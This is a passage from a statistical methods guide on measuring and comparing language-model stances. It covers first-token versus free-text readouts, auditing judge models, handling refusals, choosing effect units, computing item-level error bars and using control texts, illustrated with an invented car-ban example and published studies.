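| First token | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Sampled yes/no answer | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Free text, replies that take a side | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Stated number, divided by 100 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The first-token and sampled answers come from the same probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 they should agree within sampling error, which is about 0.03 per question here. A larger gap usually means the token list is incomplete, a top-p cut-off has removed an answer, or many replies start with a preamble.

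The stated number measures how strongly the model supports the ban rather than how likely it is to answer "yes". A model that mildly supports the ban could reasonably state 60 and still answer "yes" every time. The stated numbers should therefore favour the same side as the other readouts and rank the items in a similar order, but their values can differ.

### Auditing the judge

The judge can also make mistakes. It should see the issue and the reply, but not the experimental condition or the first-token score. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) gave their judge only the statement under debate and a single message from a participant.

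Simple programs are a poor substitute for a judge. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, labelled 2,070 replies to survey questions by hand and tested several ways of extracting the chosen option. String matching extracted the correct option 55% of the time. A small language model given no examples did so 35% of the time, but it reached 99% after training on about 1,000 of the labelled replies.

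Judges are much better at identifying which side a reply takes than how strongly it supports that side. Samway and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rate open answers about human rights on a five-point scale from strong rejection to strong endorsement. To check the model's ratings, two people rated 100 of the answers. They gave the same rating to 56% of them and were within one point of each other on 95%. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.43. The judge differed from either person by two or more points on four answers. It therefore rarely made a large error, but one-point differences between conditions would mean little when two careful readers differ that often.

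Huang gave the judges an easier task. Models read a moral dilemma with two possible courses of action and stated their decision in free text. Two judges from different model families then recorded each reply as choosing one course, choosing the other, or making no clear commitment. They agreed on 99.30% of the replies that both had scored, with a kappa of 0.985. The judges never recorded opposite choices for the 22,471 replies that both considered committed, so all 159 disagreements were about whether a reply had committed to a course.

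The audit also needs human readers. Huang and colleagues had native speakers check 400 replies in four languages. The speakers agreed with the judge on 95.5% of the replies and never chose the side opposite to the judge's. The judge's own labels matched on about 96% to 98% of repeated prompts, so some of the disagreement with human readers may be random.

For the car ban, the researcher could have two people label 200 replies, with extra cases from each condition and from replies that the judge found unclear. The researcher should also run a second judge from another developer and swap the order of the labels in the judge's prompt. The researcher should report results separately for each topic, because a scorer can work well on one and badly on another. Liu and colleagues also scored messages with embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers. These scores separated the chatbot's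 messages from participants' mostly opposing messages by 1.42 standard deviations on whether social media makes people stupid, but by only 0.37 on government surveillance.

A judge model can also decline to rate answers. Samway and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 4, which declined to rate more than half of them. If a judge declines more often for one side of an issue, the remaining ratings are biased.

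### Refusals and replies without a position

Of the 200 free-text replies about the car ban, 92 support it, 28 oppose it, 60 take no clear position and 20 refuse to answer. The free-text figure of 0.77 is 92 divided by the 120 replies that take a side. The share would be 0.86 if the other 80 replies had all supported the ban, and 0.46 if they had all opposed it.

Dividing by only the replies that take a side can hide a large change. Suppose that after an intervention 46 replies support the ban, 14 oppose it, 60 take no position and 80 refuse. The free-text figure is still 0.77, although the model now supports the ban in 23% of its replies, down from 46%. The researcher should report all four counts for each condition. The yes-probability also hides refusals, because it counts only "yes" and "no".

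Llama 2 7B refused to answer survey questions up to 51.4% of the time in experiments by Wang and colleagues. They counted a reply as a refusal if it chose the option "Refused" or declined to choose any option. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave their classifier separate labels for "no correct answer", "refusal" and "I do not know". The distinction matters because a reply that an issue is too close to decide is some evidence of the model's stance, while a refusal to discuss politics is not.

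How often a model avoids taking a position also depends on the request. In Huang's dilemmas, both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. His prompt asked models to choose between two courses of action. An open-ended question such as "What do you think about banning cars?" would probably produce more hedging.

### The dispute over first tokens

Two older studies appear to give opposite advice about whether to trust probabilities or text. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) asked whether researchers can learn what a model knows about language by questioning it. A direct measurement compares, for example, the probabilities the model gives to "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". With what Hu and Levy call a metalinguistic prompt, researchers instead quote the phrase and ask the model which word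 is likely to come next.

Hu and Levy compared direct probability measurement with three prompts that ask the model for its judgment. In four experiments, models predicted the last word of a sentence, chose the more plausible of two words, judged single sentences, and chose the better of two sentences. The six models came from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. Direct probabilities generally did as well as the prompts or better, and agreement between the two methods fell as the prompts became less like next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model that fails such a prompt may still have the linguistic knowledge being tested.

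This result supports a yes/no opinion score less than it first appears to. One of their metalinguistic prompts is the yes/no question "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?", and they read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the answer. In their terms, the question about the car ban is also a metalinguistic prompt, even though its score comes from logprobs. Opinions are hard to measure directly, because the probability of the sentence "Cities should ban private cars" depends partly on how often people write such sentences, whatever position the model would take.

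Wang and colleagues tested whether the most probable option letter at the first token matches the option chosen in the full text that users read. They gave six instruction-tuned models 414 OpinionQA survey questions about public issues, with the options in ten different orders. The mismatch rate was 66.2% for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, but a considerable share had other causes.

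The programs always generated the most probable token, so if a reply opened with an option letter, the first-token method chose that letter too. The reply and the method could disagree only if the reply opened with something else, such as "Sure", or later contradicted its first letter. When a reply opens with something else, the option letters share only a small part of the probability, which a coverage figure would show.

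That remainder can be misleading. When one prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method selected C for about 85% of Llama 2 70B's answers, compared with 32.1% when the prompt just asked the model to start with a letter. The text answers were spread much more evenly over the options.

*Look at the Text* found that the first token and the text gave different answers on 10.2% (Mistral 7B) to 56.8% (Gemma 7B) of questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Gemma's accuracy was 30.2% when measured by the first token and 50.8% when measured by the text. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so the researchers also tried reading its third token. This was slightly more robust to changes in the question, but still less robust than the text. In Mistral, where the first token and the text mostly agreed, the text was no more robust than the first token.

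The two positions are compatible because the studies measured different things. Hu and Levy studied next-word prediction, which the probabilities measure directly. Wang and colleagues studied what a model tells a user, so they used its text as their standard. A researcher has to check the text when reporting a model's stated opinion, but not when comparing two verb forms. The models in these studies are several generations old, so their mismatch rates are a poor guide to current models.

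### Evidence from newer studies

The choice of readout still has large effects. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch et al., 2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open-weight models, across 32 million simulated answers. The models predicted how particular people in the United States and Germany had voted or answered attitude questions. The researchers scored the predictions with macro F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that gives each answer option equal weight.

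On the three voting surveys, this score was 0.15 to 0.24 higher when the model had to give a short structured reply containing one of the valid options than when first-token probabilities were used. On the attitude survey, the gain was 0.015 and not statistically significant. Some of the difference arose because the methods that read token probabilities failed more often to produce a valid answer, which counted as wrong.

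First-token answers also changed more when the researchers reversed the options or replaced their text with letters. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement across these variants (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.27 for first tokens, 0.74 for the restricted reply and 0.76 for open answers that the same model then classified. Ahnert and colleagues measured accuracy against real votes and survey answers, so their results show which method best predicts people but cannot show which best measures the model's own stance.

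Samway and colleagues found that the answer format can change the conclusion about a model's own positions. They compared the probabilities of the ratings "1" to "5" with judgments of the models' open answers to the same human-rights scenarios. The two distributions were close in Qwen 2.5 72B but far apart in Llama 3.3 70B. They also collected ratings from four people on 20 scenarios. No model differed significantly from these people on the rating scale, but nine of eleven did in their open answers, mostly by endorsing restrictions on rights more often.

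With so few scenarios, finding no significant difference on the rating scale is weak evidence that models and people agree. The open answers were also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, while the rating probabilities were equivalent to a temperature of 1. This mismatch could explain part of the gap between the distributions.

Huang found much better agreement. He measured each model's stance on the dilemmas with 24 differently worded rating questions and compared it with the free-text decisions. The median correlation across dilemmas was 0.87, the same as between the free-text decisions and the stance estimate $z$ from yes/no answers. Both comparisons use averages over opposite wordings, which cancel much of the response bias. If a rating scale were shown in only one form, any preference the model has for particular numbers would remain in the result.

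None of these comparisons separates the effect of how a question is asked from the effect of how the reply is read. Huang and colleagues separated the two by scoring the same replies in two ways. They told models to answer with a sentence beginning with "yes" or "no". A fixed rule scored the opening word, and a judge scored the whole sentence. Because the text was identical, any disagreement between the scores had to come from how the reply was read.

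| | Plain question | Negative question |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replies on which the readings disagree | 3.3% | 31.3% |
| Median correlation across stories | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Mean absolute difference between story scores | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The fixed rule fails on replies such as "Yes, I do not think cities should ban cars," because "yes" is an ambiguous answer to a negative question. When other judges re-examined replies whose opening word conflicted with the rest of the sentence, they upheld the sentence's meaning in 93% to 96% of cases after negative questions, but only about half the time after plain ones. The opening word was therefore often right after plain questions, and the true disagreement rate may be nearer 2%.

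The sentences that followed negative questions also had a median correlation of 0.94 with free sentences about the same stories. The negative wording changed how the models used "yes" but barely changed their judgments. So if a question is plainly worded and a current model begins its reply with "yes" or "no", that word is a good guide to the sentence that follows.

### Why a high correlation can mislead

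Correlations between readouts look high when the items include questions on which nearly every model agrees. In the table, the invented model answers seven questions about traffic. Each value is the probability given to the side named in the first column, averaged over both wordings. For simplicity, the average across all models is the same for both readouts.

| Position | First token | Free text | Average of all models |
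|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Let ambulances into city centres | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Keep crossings outside schools | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Ban private cars from centres | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Ban deliveries at night | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Close main streets on Sundays | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Let cars drive on pavements | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Abolish the driving test | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The correlation between the score and what the model says outright is 0.94. But the two differ on which side the model takes on night deliveries and Sunday closures, and across the three contested issues their correlation is only 0.09. The four one-sided questions produce nearly all of the overall correlation, since any two measures that distinguish ambulances in the centre from cars on the pavement would correlate highly.

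A residual correlation removes what all models share. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two readouts of item $i$, and $\bar{x}_i$ and $\bar{y}_i$ are their averages over all models, then:

$$r_{\text{residual}} = \operatorname{corr}(x_i - \bar{x}_i,\; y_i - \bar{y}_i), \qquad \text{mean absolute difference} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i - y_i|$$

In the example, the residual correlation is −0.03, so the two readouts do not agree on how this model differs from the others. The mean absolute difference is 0.09 over all seven items and 0.19 over the contested three. This measure also includes any constant gap between the readouts, which a correlation cannot detect. If every free-text value were 0.10 lower than the first-token value, the correlation would still be 1, but the mean absolute difference would be 0.10.

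Huang and colleagues report both ordinary and residual correlations for their moral stories. Among the pairs of readouts that agreed well, every median ordinary correlation was at least 0.90, but the median residual correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.93. They also tested whether a model's answers in one language most resembled its own answers in another language. They did in 25 of 48 cases with ordinary correlations and in 39 with residual correlations, because removing the shared judgments made the differences between models easier to see. Huang's correlation of 0.87 may also partly reflect shared judgments, since the models in that study broadly agreed on the ranking of the dilemmas.

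Correlations between shifts have a similar problem. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot always argued against the participant's initial view, so it pushed supporters down the scale and opponents up. If a researcher pools both groups, two measures will correlate strongly even if they register only the direction of the push. Liu and colleagues call this pooled directional variance and warn against treating such correlations as evidence of validity. After they recoded the shifts so that positive meant toward the chatbot's side, their judge's scores correlated only modestly with the participants' own reports, and the embedding scores did not correlate significantly with them.

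The effect can be large. In an invented example, three texts in favour of the ban move the first-token score by +0.10, +0.20 and +0.30 and the free-text score by +0.30, +0.20 and +0.10. Three texts against it produce the same shifts in the opposite direction. The correlation over all six texts is +0.71. When the researcher recodes each shift as movement toward the side the text argues for, the correlation becomes −1, because the texts that move one score most move the other least.

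### Is the explicit answer the standard?

If the researcher wants to know what users will read, any difference between the score and the model's free text is an error in the score. The difference may not be an error when the goal is to measure a stance, because free text also has weaknesses as a measure of stance.

Free text is sometimes the less stable measure. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the options and asked models to select one, Mixtral's text answers varied more than its first-token choices did. Free text can also lose detail. Huang and colleagues found that 81% of the story scores from free sentences were at one end of the scale, compared with 49% when models chose between lettered statements. They suggest this may be why the free sentences identified a model across languages in only 15 of 48 cases, compared with 39 for the lettered statements.

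Stated numbers look more precise, but they can contradict one another. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, studied simulations in which each model-driven agent states the probability that a claim is true after seeing its own previous estimate and those of its neighbours. They then asked about the opposite claim and reversed all the numbers in the prompt to match. If the first answer is $q_0$ and the second is $q_1$, a consistent model should make the discrepancy zero:

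$$\delta = q_0 + q_1 - 1$$

In 2,304 situations from a running simulation, Qwen3-4B's two answers added up to 1.18 on average. On 48 real claims from fact-checkers, the average sum was 1.19. Sums above and below one partly cancelled in that second average, and the mean absolute difference from one was 0.33. In a separate test with exact opposites, such as a token that is either red or blue, all three models failed. The discrepancy was two to ten times as large as the effect of a paraphrase, and it remained after averaging 80 repeated answers.

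This is the response bias of a reversed pair in numerical form. With $p_+ = q_0$ and $p_- = 1 - q_1$, the discrepancy $\delta$ equals $b$. Imel and Qi correct for it by averaging the first answer with the complement of the second, which gives $(q_0 + 1 - q_1)/2$, or $(1 + z)/2$ in the earlier notation. For the car ban, the model states 65 for the ban and 45 for allowing cars. These sum to 110, so $\delta$ is 0.10, and the corrected value is 0.60.

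On factual claims, the repaired answer can be worse than the better of the two originals. Opinions have no right answer to show which original is better, so averaging is the sensible default. Reminding the model that the two outcomes are complementary is less dependable. The reminder made Gemma-3-4B more consistent but increased Qwen's discrepancy by about 0.1 when the prompt contained no evidence. Imel and Qi tested only three small models on factual claims, and larger models may do better.

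A stated number also can't replace the model's answer probabilities. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer survey questions as simulated Americans, repeating each question 50 times per person. It gave the same answer all 50 times for 57% of the person-question pairs. They then compared the answers of 100 simulated people with real survey results, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. The distance was 0.46 for the simulated answers and 0.22 when they asked the model to describe the distribution of Americans' answers directly.

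The model could therefore state a spread of opinion that its own answers did not show. Jang and colleagues asked about a population, so this does not tell us which readout best reflects the model's own view. But it does mean that the same model can give a stated 60 and a yes-probability of 0.99 without either being a measurement error. Instruction-tuned models gave more concentrated answers than their base versions in all three model families compared, which is consistent with earlier results from Durmus and colleagues.

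### What to do when the readouts disagree

The researcher should settle the procedure before seeing the results:

1. If first-token and sampled yes/no answers differ by more than sampling error, find the cause before using either.
2. If the opening word and the rest of the same reply disagree, use the whole reply. Check some of the conflicts by hand, and reword the question if they are common.
3. If most free-text replies refuse or take no position, describe the score as the model's leaning when it has to choose.
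4. If balanced yes/no answers and free text favour different sides, report both and do not claim a stance that holds across formats. Free text takes priority for claims about what users will read, and the yes/no score for claims about closed questions.
5. Average stated numbers over the reversed pair and use them to compare degrees of agreement, but do not let them decide between yes/no answers and free text.

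In the invented example, all four readouts show support for the ban, so the researcher can report that the model leans toward it and add that 40% of the free-text replies take no side. If the free-text figure had been 0.35 instead of 0.77, the researcher would have to report that the model supports the ban when it must answer yes or no, but more often opposes it when it takes a side in its own words.

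## Deciding whether a shift is real

Suppose the researcher in the invented example adds an essay in favour of the car ban to the prompt and asks both questions again. The probability of "yes" to "Ban cars?" rises from 0.60 to 0.67, and the probability of "no" to "Allow cars?" rises from 0.80 to 0.85, so the average for the pro-ban side rises from 0.70 to 0.76. The researcher has to decide whether a six-point rise is large, and whether an essay on another subject would have had the same effect.

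### Units of effect

Probability points and log-odds can rank the same shifts in opposite orders:

| Change in probability | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 10 | 0.41 |
| 0.70 to 0.76 | 6 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 to 0.97 | 2 | 0.53 |

The change from 0.95 to 0.97 is large in log-odds because it cuts the probability of the other answer from 0.05 to 0.03. Points are better for predicting how often the answer will change, since a rise of 0.06 means six more pro-ban answers in every hundred. Log-odds are better for comparing issues that start at different probabilities, provided the intervention adds roughly the same amount to the log-odds of each.

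The choice of unit can reverse the sign of the average shift. If an essay moves one item from 0.50 to 0.60 and another from 0.97 to 0.95, the average is +0.04 in probability but −0.06 in log-odds. A study should therefore choose its main unit in advance and report the other as well.

Log-odds are hard to interpret when the starting probability is tiny. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) studied how a "student" model picks up a "teacher" model's preference by training on the teacher's unrelated output, such as number sequences. After such training, a Qwen2.5-7B student mentioned Trump in about 78% of completions, compared with about 0.06% for a control student whose teacher lacked the preference. The difference in log-odds, or log-odds ratio, was about 8.6.

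A model that started at 50% would have to reach 99.98% to match that figure. Even a rise from 0.06% to 0.6% would give a log-odds ratio of 2.3, slightly more than a rise from 50% to 90%. Van der Weijden and colleagues warn that the measure depends heavily on the baseline rate, so a log-odds ratio should always appear with the two probabilities used to calculate it.

#### Standardised differences

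Psychologists often divide a difference by a standard deviation to get Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean difference}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These benchmarks come from research on people, where the standard deviation usually describes how much people differ from one another. In a study of a language model, it may describe something else. Suppose the researcher measures the essay's effect on 40 issues and again finds an average shift of 0.06:

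| Standard deviation used | Value | $d$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scores across the 40 issues | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Shifts across the 40 issues | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Repeated readings of the average score | 0.005 | 12 |

The last row shows how a modest shift can produce a very large $d$. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) report such values in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*. They trained models to answer political surveys as a particular voter, candidate or party would, and scored the predictions with macro F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. To compare training methods, they calculated $d$ using the standard deviation across eight runs of the same trained models. Ten of the 36 values for macro F1 were above 10.

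The largest $d$, 21.95, is for average scores of 70.73 and 23.31. That gap is big, but $d$ is so high because the scores varied by only about two points between runs. In another comparison, a gain of 3.3 points gave a $d$ of 2.67, more than three times the threshold for "large". These values show that a difference would appear again in another round of sampling, but not that it is important or would hold for other voters or questions.

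Converting a log-odds ratio to $d$ leaves it just as dependent on the rare baseline. A standard formula multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt{3}/\pi$, which turns 8.6 into 4.7. It is clearer to report the raw shift with its starting point and, if $d$ is included, to state which standard deviation was used.

### Using a prompt as a yardstick

The shift that a known-stance prompt produces can serve as a unit for other shifts. If $\bar{y}$ is the average score over the items, the prompt-anchored shift is:

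$$A = \frac{\bar{y}_{\text{intervention}} - \bar{y}_{\text{baseline}}}{\bar{y}_{\text{prompt}} - \bar{y}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The invented model scored 0.95 when told to support the ban. The essay's shift in probability was $0.06/0.25$, or 24%, as large as the prompt's. In log-odds, the baseline is 0.85, the essay gives 1.15 and the prompt gives 2.94, so the share is 15%. It is lower because log-odds stretch the top of the probability scale, where most of the remaining distance to 0.95 lies.

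The percentage also depends on the prompt and the direction of the shift. The paraphrased instruction, which repeated none of the question's wording, produced a score of 0.90, and the essay achieved 30% of that prompted shift. The opposing prompt lowers the score to 0.07, so an essay against the ban that lowered it by 0.06 would achieve only 10% of the prompted shift. A study should therefore report the exact anchor prompt and its score along with the percentage.

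A small denominator makes the ratio unstable. If the prompt moves an item only from 0.94 to 0.95, a shift of 0.02 counts as 200%. The researcher should therefore average over the items before dividing, as the formula does, rather than average the items' separate percentages. The researcher can get an interval for $A$ with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random set from the original items, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the ratio for each set.

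When the shift comes from training, it can be compared with the shift produced by putting a few of the training examples in the original model's prompt. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers. They used a judge model to score how far its answers had moved on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. For comparison, they gave the original model a few-shot prompt containing five question-and-answer pairs from the training data, presented as examples of how it had answered before and should answer now. They did this with five random selections of pairs and averaged the results.

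On new economics questions, the few-shot prompt reproduced most of the shift that training caused. On other subjects, training moved the answers further than the prompt did, and the examples from the right-leaning data reproduced little of the shift on most of these subjects. Graham and colleagues call the difference between the training shift and the few-shot shift amplification. A ratio would be hard to use because the few-shot shift is sometimes close to zero.

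They also applied the few-shot method to data that another team had used to train a model to claim consciousness. On the relevant measure, the trained model scored 31.5%, the few-shot prompt 27.4%, and a prompt that assigned the persona outright 82.3%. Training thus looks slightly stronger than the few-shot prompt and much weaker than the persona prompt. The few-shot prompt is the better comparison for measuring what training adds beyond the content of the examples, while the persona prompt shows how far the score can move.

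Graham and colleagues also express some shifts as a percentage of the shift in another trained model. Training GPT-4.1 on fifty examples of workplace advice written from a perspective that favours the affected employee moved its answers leftward about 90% as far as training it on left-leaning economics answers did. This figure is not comparable with the essay's 24%, because its anchor is another training set, while the essay's is an instruction. The anchor also needs to come from the same model as the shift, because the same data can move models by different amounts. The left-leaning economics data moved GPT-4.1 by 0.17 on the judge's scale but Gemma 3 12B by only 0.09.

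### Error bars over items

A confidence interval for the shift should show how much the measured shift could have differed if the researcher had written different questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard method, which treats the questions as a sample from a population of possible questions.

In the invented study, one item is one issue. The researcher averages both wordings and both option orders into a single score, so 40 issues with four prompts each count as 40 items, not 160. The same items appear with and without the essay, so the researcher calculates the shift $d_i$ for each item and works with those differences:

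$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{\text{SD}(d_i)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With a mean shift of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is $0.15/\sqrt{40}$, or 0.024. The 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.11, so a true mean shift of zero would be surprising.

Ignoring the pairing would hide this result. Scores vary widely between issues, with a standard deviation of 0.25 here, because a model may favour bus lanes much more than parking fees. If the researcher treated the two conditions as separate sets of 40 items, the standard error would be 0.056 and the interval would run from −0.05 to 0.17, which includes zero. Pairing removes the variation between issues that both conditions share.

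#### Why more calls do not add items

Repeating a request makes the score for that item more precise, but it doesn't tell the researcher anything about other issues. If the shift varies between items with standard deviation $\tau$, and each item's measured shift has additional noise with variance $v$ when it rests on one call per condition, then with $k$ calls per condition the standard error is:

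$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + v/k}{n}}$$

Suppose the researcher counts sampled answers instead of reading logprobs, and the model gives the pro-ban answer about 70% of the time on every item:

| Items | Sampled answers per item and condition | Standard error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 10 | 0.040 |
| 40 | 100 | 0.026 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.024 |
| 160 | 100 | 0.013 |

Quadrupling the number of items halves the standard error, while going from 100 to 1,000 answers per item barely reduces it. Logprobs from a local model remove nearly all of the sampling noise, but the standard error with 40 items is still 0.024. Huang also counts items rather than calls, and treats the sample size as at most 18, the number of dilemmas in the main analysis, despite making 1.35 million calls.

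#### Related items

Forty questions may also contain less information than 40 independent ones. If they cover eight topics with five questions each, an essay that shifts one question on parking will probably shift the other four as well. The clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each topic $c$ before squaring them:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar{d})\Big)^2}$$

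If the shifts of the five questions within each topic have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the mean shift rises by a factor of $1 + (5-1)\times 0.3 = 2.2$. The 40 questions then give about as much information as 18 independent ones. This larger variance and the small number of topics, only eight, widen the 95% interval to roughly −0.02 to 0.14, so the evidence for a shift is inconclusive. Five rewordings of one question are an extreme case, because their shifts may be almost identical.

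In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked six models how likely they were to endorse a message, on a scale from 1 to 5, as a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user. This gave 18 combinations of model and role for each of 7,730 tweets. Their regression accounts for differences between models but has no term for the individual tweet, so it treats ratings of the same tweet as independent. The standard error of 0.012 is therefore probably too small for comparisons between different tweets. Their main result, that tweets with persuasion techniques scored 0.81 points lower for the typical user, is large enough to be little affected, but a shift of 0.03 would be doubtful.

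An interval over items also doesn't measure how much the shift would vary between essays. To claim that essays in favour of the ban generally shift the model's answers, a researcher needs to test several such essays and treat them as a sample too. Two training runs on the same data can also give different models, so van der Weijden and colleagues repeated training with five random seeds.

### Subtracting what a control text does

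The essay may have moved the score only because it made the prompt longer or mentioned cities. To test this, the researcher replaces the essay with a control text of the same kind and length that takes no side on the issues. In the invented study, the control text shifts the same 40 items by an average of 0.04, also toward the pro-ban side, with the same standard deviation of 0.15. The 95% interval for this average shift runs from −0.01 to 0.09.

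The researcher has to compare the essay's shift with the control text's shift directly, item by item. The fact that only the essay's interval excludes zero doesn't show that the essay works and the control text doesn't. The average difference between the two shifts is 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.12, which gives a standard error of 0.019 and an interval of about −0.02 to 0.06. The essay may have added something beyond the control text, but the researcher can't confirm that from this study. If the true difference is 0.02, the researcher would need about 280 items for an 80% chance of detecting it.

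Another comparison uses a text on the opposite side. If a similar essay against the ban lowered the score by 0.05, the 0.11 difference between the two scores would exclude any effect the essays share, such as that of prompt length. But this comparison could not show how much each essay contributed on its own.

The control for a training intervention should be a model trained in the same way on neutral data. Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on balanced answers to the economics questions, and these models ended up to the right of the original. Comparing the models trained on slanted answers with the original would therefore overstate the effect of the right-leaning slant and understate the effect of the left-leaning one. The researchers suggest that "balanced" economics answers still have right-leaning implications relative to the original model, but the movement could also come partly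 from training on dry economics answers of any kind.

A separate check uses control items, which are questions whose answers the intervention should not change, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Answers to these barely moved after the economics training, but the check failed on the food-safety data. A model trained on accurate advice rewritten in the tone of a wellness magazine moved by 0.49 toward credulous answers on health, but also by 0.27 on the control items. More than half of the health shift may therefore have been a change in tone that the judge model detected, or a general change in how the model answered.

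### How much scores vary without an intervention

Repeating a measurement shows how large a difference can arise by chance. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) did this when studying how the phrasing of a request affects agreement. It gave 106 models 20 everyday decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and compared the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?" with "Luna is the better choice, right?" and "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" Each model answered about both options, so its own preference between them cancelled out. The scores come from four sampled replies per prompt.

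On average, models agreed 7.1 points less often with "right?" than with the neutral question, and 27.3 points more often with "maybe?" than with "right?" The effect of "right?" varied widely, from −42 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to +32 in MythoMax 13B. In five of six model families, older models agreed more under "right?" or showed little change, while newer ones agreed less. Newer models are usually more capable, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether capability or a change in training was responsible.

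Parikh later measured the effect of "right?" again in 91 of the models. The models ranked in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93, and the mean effect only went from −7.2 to −7.5. Individual effects changed by 4 points on average. Seven effects, all near zero, changed sign, and 22 gained or lost significance. The overall finding was therefore much more reliable than the list of models with significant effects.

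Random sampling could explain all of this change. Each rate is based on 160 replies, and if every reply were a coin toss, sampling alone would change the effect by about 6 points on average. Real replies are less random, so the expected change is smaller, but a change of 4 points is not evidence that the models had changed.

Parikh also repeated the test with balanced A and B labels in place of "yes" and "no". Of the 49 models whose agreement had clearly fallen under "right?", 48 still showed a fall. The increases were less robust. MythoMax's effect shrank from +32 points to +4, Phi-4's from +24 to +6, and Qwen 2.5 72B's from +16 to 0. A retest with "yes" and "no" would probably have shown the same increases again, because a bias toward "yes" would affect both tests.

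Rewording a prompt can change a model's ratings far more than running the same prompt again. Antelmi and colleagues ran every rating with three random seeds, at a temperature close to zero, and found an average standard deviation of about 0.018 points on the five-point scale. They also tried a second prompt, which asked how far the model would "support" the message instead of how likely it was to "endorse" it. After they put both sets of ratings on the same scale, the mean absolute difference between them was 1.05 points for tweets and 0.81 for news excerpts.

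The second prompt also reversed the scale, making 1 the strongest support, so this difference is not due to wording alone. A model that tends to answer "4" whichever way the scale runs would appear to move by two points. The differences also go in both directions, so the average rating may have changed by much less than a point. But an error bar based on the three seeds would have left out nearly all of this variation. For the car ban, the researcher should measure the essay's shift under several wordings and report how much the shift varies, not just the score.

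The same caution applies to the wording of the intervention. "Luna is the better choice, right?" and "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" reveal the user's preference equally clearly. But Parikh found that the second wording raised agreement by 24 points on average and in 105 of 106 models, including those that most strongly resisted the first. A researcher who tested only one of them would reach the wrong conclusion about how models respond to a user's preference.

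### Why items near a tie move most

Huang describes how scores saturate near 0 and 1 with a logistic model, fitted to the answers about moral dilemmas:

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's stance on a dilemma, from −1 to +1, estimated from rating questions. As before, $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of the same side under opposite forms of the question. The offset $m$ measures how much the form shifts the answer, in units of stance. The width $s$ measures how gradually the answer changes with the model's stance. A small $s$ means the answer flips abruptly near the tie.

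The expression in brackets is the log-odds. If we assume that an essay adds an amount $\delta$ to $\theta$, it adds $\delta/s$ to the log-odds of every item, but the change in probability depends on the starting point:

$$\Delta p \approx p\,(1-p)\,\frac{\delta}{s}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at 0.50 and shrinks toward both ends. An essay that adds 0.305 to the log-odds, enough to take the car ban from 0.70 to 0.76, would have these effects:

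| Before | After | Points |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0.576 | 7.6 |
| 0.70 | 0.760 | 6.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.963 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.993 | 0.3 |

The average shift in probability therefore depends on how many of the chosen items are near a tie. It also depends on $s$, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 in Huang's fits. At an exact tie, a change of 0.05 in stance would raise the probability by 34 points in a model with the smallest $s$ and by about 1 point in a model with the largest. So a larger shift in one model than in another does not by itself show that the first model's stance changed more.

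Huang fitted the formula to changes in question form, not to persuasive texts, so applying it to an essay is an extrapolation. The fit also assumes that opposite forms push the answer by equal amounts in opposite directions. Still, it shows why a small average effect can have different causes:

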